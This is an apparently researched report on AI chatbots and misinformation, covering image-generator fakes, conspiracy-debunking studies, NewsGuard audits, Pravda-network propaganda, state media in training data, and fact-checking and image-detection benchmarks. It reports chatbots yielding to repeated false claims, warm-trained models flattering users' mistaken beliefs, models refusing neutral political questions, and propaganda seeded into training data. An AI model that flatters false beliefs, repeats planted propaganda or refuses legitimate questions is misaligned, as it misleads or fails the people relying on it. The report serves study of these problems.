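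This is the clearest recent sign that rejecting a falsehood and refusing to illustrate it are separate behaviours. It is still imperfect evidence about any single model, because a chatbot may pass image requests to a different model with its own filters, and some of the tools were not chatbots at all. "Every tool" also isn't a rate. A tool that complied with just 5% of requests would have an 87% chance of producing at least one fake in 40 independent attempts. Norden said that each tool made "at least a decent number", so the true rates were presumably higher than that, but they can't be compared directly with the 41% of tests in which image generators produced election disinformation in CCDH's *Fake Image Factories*, from 2024. (CCDH is the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.)

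In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated the image tests on six generators (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026) and found that only one company, apparently OpenAI, had made real safety improvements. Ahmed reports that ChatGPT answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the earlier round it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Since these products change every few months, a test result from the spring may be out of date by the election.

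The researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. A Californian law that took effect on 2 August requires companies to embed digital labels in AI-generated images, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots weren't checking for them. Norden described Gemini as the exception. It read the labels, became better at identifying AI images and was more open about its uncertainty.

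### Legitimate requests for false sentences

None of these tests gives a model credit for writing falsehoods when it should. MASK deliberately leaves out fiction and obvious role-play, and it counts a refusal as not lying, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect honesty score. The Brennan Center's tests also reward refusals. Training a model only to do well on these tests could make it useless to satirists, novelists and fact-checkers.

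How many people this would affect depends on who is asking. Suppose that 1,000 people request text containing a false claim and 20 of them want to deceive someone. A filter that catches 43% of the deceivers, like Llama Guard 3 in English, and wrongly blocks 10% of everyone else would stop about nine deceivers and 98 other people. (Apart from the 43%, the figures are invented.)

Fact-checkers, like propagandists, often need to write false sentences. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* describes a project that used a language model to write "prebunking" articles, which warn readers about a rumour before they encounter it. Such an article has to state the rumour clearly enough for readers to understand it, so a model that refused to state false claims would have been no help. But the article must not be so persuasive that readers believe the rumour, and the team needed many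 attempts before they got the model to weaken the claims instead of repeating them word for word.

A model's ability to write fiction may be harder to protect. In the weight-editing experiments, edits based on falsehoods in stories reduced lying by an average of 22.2 percentage points across five models, compared with 13.5 for edits based on direct orders to lie. Apparently models use some of the same weights for lying and for writing fiction. If so, an edit that stops a model lying might also make it worse at fiction, and would need to be tested for this before anyone adopted it.

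Some refusals have little to do with falsehood. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, then asked neutrally whether the models could answer questions about the same topics. They classed a refusal of the neutral question as censorship, because that question contains nothing harmful, and found censorship in most of the models. Qwen 2.5, for example, refused a query that was sensitive in China but answered one that was sensitive in France. The neutral question is a rough test, since a model might also decline because it knows little about the topic. Even so, a high refusal rate on political requests does not by itself show that a model is careful about the truth.

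Some responses fall between compliance and refusal. Yadav and colleagues have a category for partial refusals, in which the model objects but gives some of what the user wanted. Brennan Center researchers saw something similar when image tools produced most of a scene but left out the incriminating detail. Ahmed thinks such compromises are often too easy to undo and that an outright refusal is sometimes better.

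Companies can also restrict content on grounds other than whether it is true. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* prohibits campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate but allows campaigns to use its tools for everyday writing and translation under human direction. The company therefore doesn't have to judge every claim, but the rule wouldn't cover a single forged memo from someone outside a campaign. ChatGPT's cartoons are a better safeguard against such a memo, because satirists can still use them and few people would mistake one for a government document. A teacher who wants realistic fakes for a lesson on spotting them would need another source.

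## Whether chatbots repeat or correct false claims in circulation

Most people who bring a false claim to a chatbot have come across it elsewhere and either believe it or wonder whether it is true. They don't want to spread it. In experiments, chatbots have been surprisingly good at changing these people's minds. Whether everyday chatbots also correct false claims depends largely on what they find when they search the web.

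### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,044 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it with evidence, while the others chatted about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell too.

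*Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The figures above come from the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September, and the conclusions still hold. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

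In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Participants' average belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject. Of the participants who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it.

They also changed one feature of the conversation at a time, using GPT-4, to find out what made it work.

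| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that GPT-4 would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

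Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The groups were small enough that the experiment could easily have missed differences under about 6 points, but facts and reasoning evidently produced most of the effect. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, nearly as much as a whole conversation. This is encouraging because many people ask a chatbot only one question.

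The method has also worked on other beliefs. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter emerging conspiracy theories.

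In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, says he now prefers to start with a chatbot or Google's AI mode instead of a traditional search engine for subjects outside his expertise. Chatbots sometimes assess who is making a claim, and they can find sources in languages the user doesn't read. In one case, a chatbot found and summarised the only existing debunk of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. Caulfield also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, which usually produces a better answer.

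The experiments can't show that ordinary chatbots reduce false beliefs, because the researchers told their chatbots which side to argue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a chatbot instructed to promote a conspiracy theory can raise belief in it about as effectively as one instructed to argue against it can lower belief. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, so they can't rely on their impression of a conversation to tell which kind of chatbot they are talking to. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, but a chatbot can also confirm a false claim without being instructed to.

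### Fifteen pieces of state propaganda

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested how chatbots answer questions about 15 false stories. Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread these stories since December 2025. For each story, NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one (why did this happen?). NewsGuard put all 30 questions to the six most popular chatbots in the United States, all of which could search the web.

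NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the story or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did none of these were complete failures, and those that did only some were "muddled". About three-quarters of the answers were debunks. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Caulfield said a teacher "would be ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

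To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR looked only at complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Both standards are lenient, because a chatbot could avoid complete failure with a caveat near the end of its answer, and a search engine could avoid it with one good link that the user might never open.

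Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while most of Microsoft Bing's did not. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

Google objected that many of the responses counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that questions about planted stories are rare in normal use. The second point is fair. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the news questions people ask concern planted stories. A chatbot that fails on a quarter of those would give a bad answer to only one news question in 400. The test therefore doesn't measure how often people receive false answers, but it is still useful for comparing products, since they all faced the same questions.

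Google's first point is weaker. Meta AI, for example, said that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine hadn't reported this; a pro-Russian network had spread a fake video in its name. Meta AI mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers wouldn't have reached. Even there, it didn't

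say that the report was fake.

### NewsGuard's own monitor

NewsGuard has audited chatbots since 2024, with less flattering results. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes the method. NewsGuard picks ten false claims that are circulating and puts each to every chatbot in three ways. If one of the claims were that tonic water protects against measles, the prompts might be:

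- neutral: "Does tonic water protect children from measles?"
- leading: "Why does tonic water protect children from measles?"
- hostile: "Write a news report about a school that stopped a measles outbreak with tonic water."

According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots gave false information in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let chatbots respond to questions about recent news but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

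The same figures imply that correct answers also became more common. Chatbots gave false information 18% of the time and no answer 31% of the time, so they debunked the claim in the other 51% of cases. A year later they debunked it in 65%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a false answer is. If a correct answer earns one point, a non-answer earns zero, and a false answer loses $p$ points, the score per 100 prompts changed from $51 - 18p$ to $65 - 35p$. The later chatbots are better only if $p$ is below about 0.82. For medical claims, where a false answer can do serious harm, the earlier chatbots' caution was probably preferable.

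NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 and found a false rate of just over 28% (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). It repeated the test in May but gave no overall rate on the report's public page.

These rates are much less precise than they look. Ten claims and three prompts make 30 answers per chatbot. For a chatbot with a false rate of 28%, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{30}} \approx 0.16$$

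or 16 percentage points either way. In August 2025, Claude had the lowest false rate, 10%, and Gemini came second with 16.67%, according to The Decoder. That is three false answers against five, which is no basis for ranking them.

Pooling the 11 chatbots gives 330 answers. If these were independent, the margin would shrink to about 5 points. But each claim accounts for 33 of the answers, and a claim that fools one chatbot is likely to fool others that find the same web pages. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

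$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per claim and $\rho$ measures how similar those answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers about different claims) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). NewsGuard hasn't published $\rho$, but even a low value of 0.1 doubles the margin to about 10 points, and 0.2 raises it to 13. Adding more chatbots would hardly help, because there would still be only ten claims.

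The fall from 35% to 28% could therefore easily be chance. Whether the rise from 18% to 35% could also be chance depends on $\rho$. The observed difference is 17 points, and the margin is 14 points with $\rho = 0.1$ but 18 with $\rho = 0.2$. The choice of claims also matters. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) dates NewsGuard's first audit to July 2024, a month before the audit that found 18%. That first audit tested chatbots only on Russian propaganda and found that they repeated it 32% of the time, which is close to the 2025 rate.

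The single percentage also combines two kinds of failure. A chatbot that fails on the neutral or leading prompt has misinformed someone who wanted the truth. On the hostile prompt, the user wants a falsehood, and the chatbot fails by not refusing. An overall rate of 28% could be the average of 10% on neutral prompts, 20% on leading ones and 54% on hostile ones (invented figures), in which case honest users would be misinformed much less often than the overall rate suggests. NPR's test had no hostile prompts and counted muddled answers as failures, so its results aren't comparable with the monitor's.

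NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI companies a product called FAILSafe, which supplies data on false claims and the websites that spread them, and alarming audits help advertise it. That is a reason for NewsGuard to publish the prompts and answers, but not a reason to assume the results are wrong. Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, has tested some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates, according to NPR.

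### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. NewsGuard blames a deliberate effort by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, argues that the sites exist to influence search engines and AI models rather than human readers. John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, described this aim openly at a meeting in Moscow, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

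Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubt that this effort has succeeded. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing the full set, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots on a single day in April 2025. They ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

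Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of those. This rate is well below NewsGuard's 33%, but the two tests used different chatbots, prompts and scoring rules. The answers came from only 13 prompts, so the 5% rate is as uncertain as NewsGuard's.

Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, only four of which used the links to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of these gaps in coverage, or "data voids", and that there is little evidence of "grooming", in which propagandists plant falsehoods for models to absorb.

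The two explanations are easier to combine than this suggests. Every invented story begins in a data void, because reliable outlets don't report events that never happened. Sadeghi gives the example of "Jepp Hansen", a nonexistent Danish fighter pilot who supposedly died in a Russian strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Until someone published a denial, a search for the name together with the strike could only find propaganda, and several chatbots repeated the story. The data void explains why they repeated it, but a propagandist had created the story.

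Neither side's test can show whether Pravda has influenced the models' training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda article found it through a web search, which it could do even if Pravda had no effect on its training. To detect grooming in the stricter sense, researchers would have to turn off web search and see whether models still repeat the network's claims.

Blocking a few sites may not stop chatbots from repeating propaganda. NewsGuard found in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated its stories from other unreliable sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports only two Pravda links in 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, although 18% of the answers cited some source tied to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for ones that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A citation isn't an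 endorsement, and a Russian source can be appropriate in an answer about Russia's position. Still, users who already lean towards a propaganda story seem more likely to receive sources that support it.

### State media and the language of the question

The evidence that propaganda affects models through their training data is stronger when a government controls much of what people publish in a language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process in China.

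They first compared CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on which leader or institution was named. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the material.

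Researchers tested whether scripted news changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2 13B, a small open model, extra training on it. After only 6,400 examples, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on randomly chosen Chinese web pages had a weaker effect.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who saw both answers in the same language, chose the one from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, which suggests that answers in Chinese aren't generally more positive. A further test covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers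 of its language. For countries with little press freedom, models gave relatively favourable answers in the local language.

A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, and the comparison between countries shows only a correlation. People in a country without a free press may write more positively about their government for reasons other than state scripts. But the training experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work. Messing, one of the researchers, also repeated parts of the original study with current models and still found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

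Language affects web search too. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which of a country's own news outlets AI systems cite. State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between languages, but tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. NPR tested only in English, so its reassuring result may not apply to Russian or Chinese questions about the same stories.

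### Users who insist

Most of these audits record one answer to one question, but real users argue with chatbots. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeated the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides, throughout a conversation. The seven models affirmed the statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. A single question would miss this problem, since any of these models would presumably say that a square has four sides if asked once.

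A chatbot's tone can make it more likely to go along with false claims. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same. They trained five models on these replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

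The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to about 12 when the user expressed an emotion as well. Training two of the models to be cold did little harm to accuracy and sometimes reduced errors, so the warmth itself seems to be responsible.

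These results are troubling for the parent with the tonic water, who is frightened and already half believes the claim. Companies have commercial reasons to make their chatbots friendly, and common tests might not reveal the resulting loss of accuracy. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on a mathematics benchmark. They got worse at trivia by 4.9 points, so a factuality benchmark would have shown some decline, but less than half as much as when users stated a false belief. All five models are old, and companies can train against this kind of agreement, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain.

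### Why memory scores predict little

SimpleQA and similar benchmarks measure what a model remembers. This is useful for old falsehoods, since a model that knows what quinine does can correct the tonic-water claim without looking anything up. But a model can't remember a story that someone invented after its training ended. For such claims the result depends mainly on the search. Let $s$ be the share of false claims for which a search finds a reliable rebuttal, $r$ the chance that the chatbot corrects the claim when it has one, and $u$ the chance that it does so without one. The share of claims it corrects is then

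$$D = s\,r + (1-s)\,u$$

Memory mostly affects $u$. With invented values of $s = 0.8$, $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.2$, the chatbot would correct 76% of the claims. Doubling $u$ to 0.4 would raise this only to 80%. If $u$ stayed at 0.2 but $s$ fell to 0.3 because the claims concerned more obscure subjects, the chatbot would correct 41%.

Published results are consistent with this, although they don't prove it. Claude Opus 4 scored about half as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, yet Claude gave slightly fewer false answers than Gemini in NewsGuard's audit around the same time. (NewsGuard may have tested other versions.) Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later, according to The Decoder. The factual knowledge in its models had presumably not declined over that year. Wack has also found that AI tools are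 wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, NPR reports.

Searching only reputable outlets wouldn't fully solve the problem. In June 2025 a story circulated that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Cargolux, the airline involved, denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard reports that The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both promoted the story, and that chatbots repeated it. A chatbot that scores well on grounding would have summarised those articles faithfully, just as it would the invented clinic's press release.

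To predict how chatbots handle such stories, a benchmark would have to test the search as well as the model, use new claims each time, and include far more than ten claims to give precise results. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. The model's memory can therefore help when an old falsehood returns a year later, but not on the day it first appears.

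## How well AI systems detect false claims and synthetic images

Some false posts aren't AI-generated, such as the old train clip that people shared after the Urda crash. An AI-generated picture of Nicolás Maduro's detention made no false claim, because the detention really happened. AI-generated text can also be true. For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi had ChatGPT write headlines for 16 news stories, half of them true.

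Fact-checking systems try to establish whether a claim is true, while image detectors try to establish how a picture was made. These are the same question only when the claim is about the picture's origin, as when someone posts an AI image as a real photograph. Even a perfect detector would miss most visual misinformation. In Chrysidis and colleagues' CONVEX dataset, only about 16% of the images were AI-generated, and the detector would correctly classify nearly all the others as not AI-generated.

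### Checking a claim

Automated fact-checking usually has four steps. Suppose a post reads: "As a nurse, I'm sick of seeing kids with measles when a glass of tonic water would have protected them."

1. Find a checkable claim. The system ignores the writer's feelings and extracts "Tonic water protects children from measles."
2. Retrieve evidence, such as medical pages about measles and quinine.
3. Give a verdict, in this case that the evidence refutes the claim.
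4. Justify the verdict by explaining which evidence supports it.

FEVER, an early benchmark for detecting false claims, appeared in 2018. Annotators wrote its claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. AVeriTeC, from 2023, instead has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), each claim comes with evidence from the web and one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. Since fact-checkers had already picked out the claims, AVeriTeC doesn't test whether a system can find claims that need checking.

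On AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, a system called HerO gave the right verdict 75.2% of the time. But a system can reach the right verdict without good evidence, especially when most of the claims are false. The 2025 AVeriTeC competition therefore gave credit for a verdict only if the system had also found adequate evidence. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a language model judged how much of the reference evidence each system had recovered. For $N$ claims, the score is

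$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{claims with the right verdict and adequate evidence}}{N}$$

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the winner scored 0.33 and the organisers' baseline 0.20. These scores aren't comparable with HerO's 75.2%, which measured only verdicts. They also depend heavily on how the organisers measured evidence. The competition's older method, which compares the wording of the evidence, put the baseline first with 0.50 and gave the winner 0.41.

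The systems did worst on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that none scored above 0.1 on these claims. This is a serious weakness when checking new rumours, because "not enough evidence" is often the right verdict in the first few hours.

### Claims whose outcome is already known

Human fact-checkers must work with what is known when a claim appears, but benchmarks usually test models on old claims. In April 2020, Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. It allowed them again in May 2021, after the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses this example to show how later knowledge can affect a test. A model may have learned the outcome in training,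 or it may find evidence published after the claim.

To check for memorised outcomes, researchers asked Qwen3-14B, an open model, to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then masked the names in the claims and asked again. The share of true claims it recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because about two-thirds of the claims were false and the model now called nearly everything false.

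However, masking is a crude test of memory because it also removes information needed to check a claim. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so one claim became, in effect, "[country] has developed a new vaccine to fight [person]", which nobody could verify. An older model that could not have learned the outcomes showed the opposite pattern, which is better evidence that memory played a part.

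Lu and Setiawan then sorted the evidence by date. Accuracy was 78.2% when the model was given only evidence published before the claim, and 84.4% when it was also given later evidence. They attribute about half of this difference to hindsight. The rest arises because many web pages have no reliable date, so a strict date split discards useful evidence along with evidence published after the claim. The split left 54% of the claims with no evidence. On a second benchmark, where little of the evidence was newer than the claims, the split made almost no difference to accuracy.

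Another approach is to test models on claims that appeared after their training ended. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 English-language claims from the last three months of 2025. They had six models write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with the evidence in the professional fact-check. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the evidence was so similar that the researchers counted the claim as contaminated.

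Some of these claims were new posts about old events, such as an English town's decision to cancel its fireworks in 2022 to avoid disturbing a walrus. Others were new but easy to refute with old facts. For example, Barron Trump can't run for the US Senate in 2028 because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

When the models could also search the web, they were 5 to 11 percentage points less accurate on uncontaminated claims than on contaminated ones, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the six. The term "contamination" is too harsh for some cases, since using the age limit for senators to check a claim is legitimate fact-checking. But this ability is weak evidence that a model can check claims about events from the same day.

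Only 154 claims were uncontaminated for all six models by every measure. On these, accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Answering "refuted" every time | 68.2% | 27.0% |

The last row is a calculation from the mix of verdicts. Of the 154 claims, 105 were false, so a program that called everything false would have been more accurate than any of the models. Such a program would be useless, so He and colleagues prefer macro-F1, a score that gives each of the three possible verdicts equal weight. All the models had a much higher macro-F1 than that program, but none reached 56%. The claims were also unusually hard, chosen because the models could say so little about them from memory, so the scores probably understate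 how well they would check an ordinary mix of claims.

### Recognising synthetic images

Chrysidis and colleagues tested image detection on 10,866 AI-generated images from CONVEX and an equal number of authentic images that people had posted with misleading captions. They tested three specialised detectors and three general models that can interpret images. The systems received only the image, without the post or any search results.

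| System | Type | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| B-Free | Specialised | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| RINE | Specialised | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| SPAI | Specialised | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |

The true positive rate is the share of synthetic images that a system labels synthetic, and the false positive rate is the share of authentic images that it labels synthetic. GPT-5-mini and Gemma 3 were about equally accurate, but Gemma 3 correctly flagged more synthetic images and wrongly flagged twice as many authentic ones.

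Every system detected a smaller share of newer synthetic images. RINE's true positive rate fell from 75% for images from early 2023 to 39% for those from late 2025, and Gemma 3's fell from 82% to 62%. False positive rates hardly changed, so a general shift toward labeling images as real does not explain the decline. Detection probably fell because newer generators leave fewer of the traces that detectors rely on. The general models' training data may also have included some of the older images, which would exaggerate these models' decline.

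Labelling errors make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. In the sample that the researchers checked by hand, 91% of the "AI-generated" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" labels were right. If all the errors were mix-ups between these two groups, GPT-5-mini's actual true positive rate would be about 59%. The dataset also contains only images that volunteers on X had flagged, so it omits synthetic images that fooled everyone. This makes the detectors look better than they are, but the effect is harder to measure.

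All six systems date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may well do better. But image generators have improved too, and most chatbots failed to recognise recent fakes in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests.

### Why a flagged image is often authentic

Half of the images in the CONVEX test were synthetic, which makes a detector's warnings look more reliable than they would be in most feeds. If a share $\pi$ of all images is synthetic, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then the share of flagged images that really are synthetic, known as precision, is

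$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

GPT-5-mini flags about 55% of synthetic images and 15% of real ones, so its precision is about 79% when half the images are synthetic. Suppose instead that only 5% are synthetic, or 50 in every 1,000.

| Per 1,000 images | Flagged as synthetic | Passed as authentic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 synthetic | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 950 authentic | 142.5 | 807.5 |

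The model flags 170 images, of which 27.5, or about 16%, are synthetic. A newspaper that rejected every flagged image would mostly reject authentic ones. To reach 80% precision with the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 15% to about 0.7%.

A "real" verdict is not much more informative. Of the 830 images the model labels real, 2.7% are synthetic, compared with 5% of all the images tested. The model's verdicts can still help someone decide which images to examine first, but they shouldn't settle whether an image is authentic.

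### Watermarks, labels and machine-written text

Generators can make detection easier by marking their output. Google's SynthID, for example, adds an invisible watermark that software can read. A valid mark is strong evidence that an image is synthetic, but an unmarked image may still be synthetic, because someone running an open model can leave the mark out. Marks also help only if people or programs check for them, and most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested did not.

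Visible labels can reduce belief in false claims. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11. But as with written news, a label could also make people doubt something true, such as Maduro's detention.

Machine-written text is harder to identify. In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that recognised only 26% of AI-written samples and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. It withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy. Current detectors may perform differently, but even a better one would not distinguish a propagandist's AI-written article from an accurate one that a journalist drafted with AI.

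### What people do with an AI verdict

A system's accuracy doesn't determine how much it helps people, because they may ignore its correct verdicts or follow its wrong ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna and colleagues tested whether AI fact-checks help people judge headlines. They showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. On average, fact-checks by humans made participants better at telling true headlines from false ones, but the AI fact-checks did not.

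The model's errors help explain this. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines as false. But it labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, with 20% labelled false and 65% unsure. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it labelled them unsure. They apparently took "unsure" as a sign that a headline might be true, which was somewhat reasonable because ChatGPT gave that label mostly to true headlines.

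ChatGPT could not search the web in that experiment and has improved a great deal since, so its error rates are out of date, but the effect of wrong answers on readers may not have changed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites another study in which people who read a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Showing people the retrieved passages was safer, presumably because they could judge the evidence for themselves.

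*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations based on a claim's wording with ones based on its social context, such as who had shared it. When both supported the same verdict, participants detected misinformation more accurately than with either alone. When the two conflicted, participants did no better than those who had no explanation. Faced with this conflict, some participants looked for more evidence, and others adopted whichever explanation fitted what they already believed.

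### Community Notes by AI

X uses AI fact-checking on a large scale. Since September 2025, it has let AI programs propose Community Notes, but people still rate the notes. X's own program is the most active, and Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

1. It collects posts that users have asked for a note on, or have asked Grok about, and predicts which ones are likely to end up with a helpful note.
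2. Two versions of Grok research each selected post and draft notes, or decline if the post doesn't need one.
3. Other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to find helpful.
4. Once a note is up for rating, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail.

In June 2026 this program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone. Of the posts that displayed a note, 42% had no note written by a human, so AI seems to have extended coverage. Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs X, but the data on notes and ratings are public, and outsiders have found similar growth. Indicator reported in May that AI accounts were writing half of the notes.

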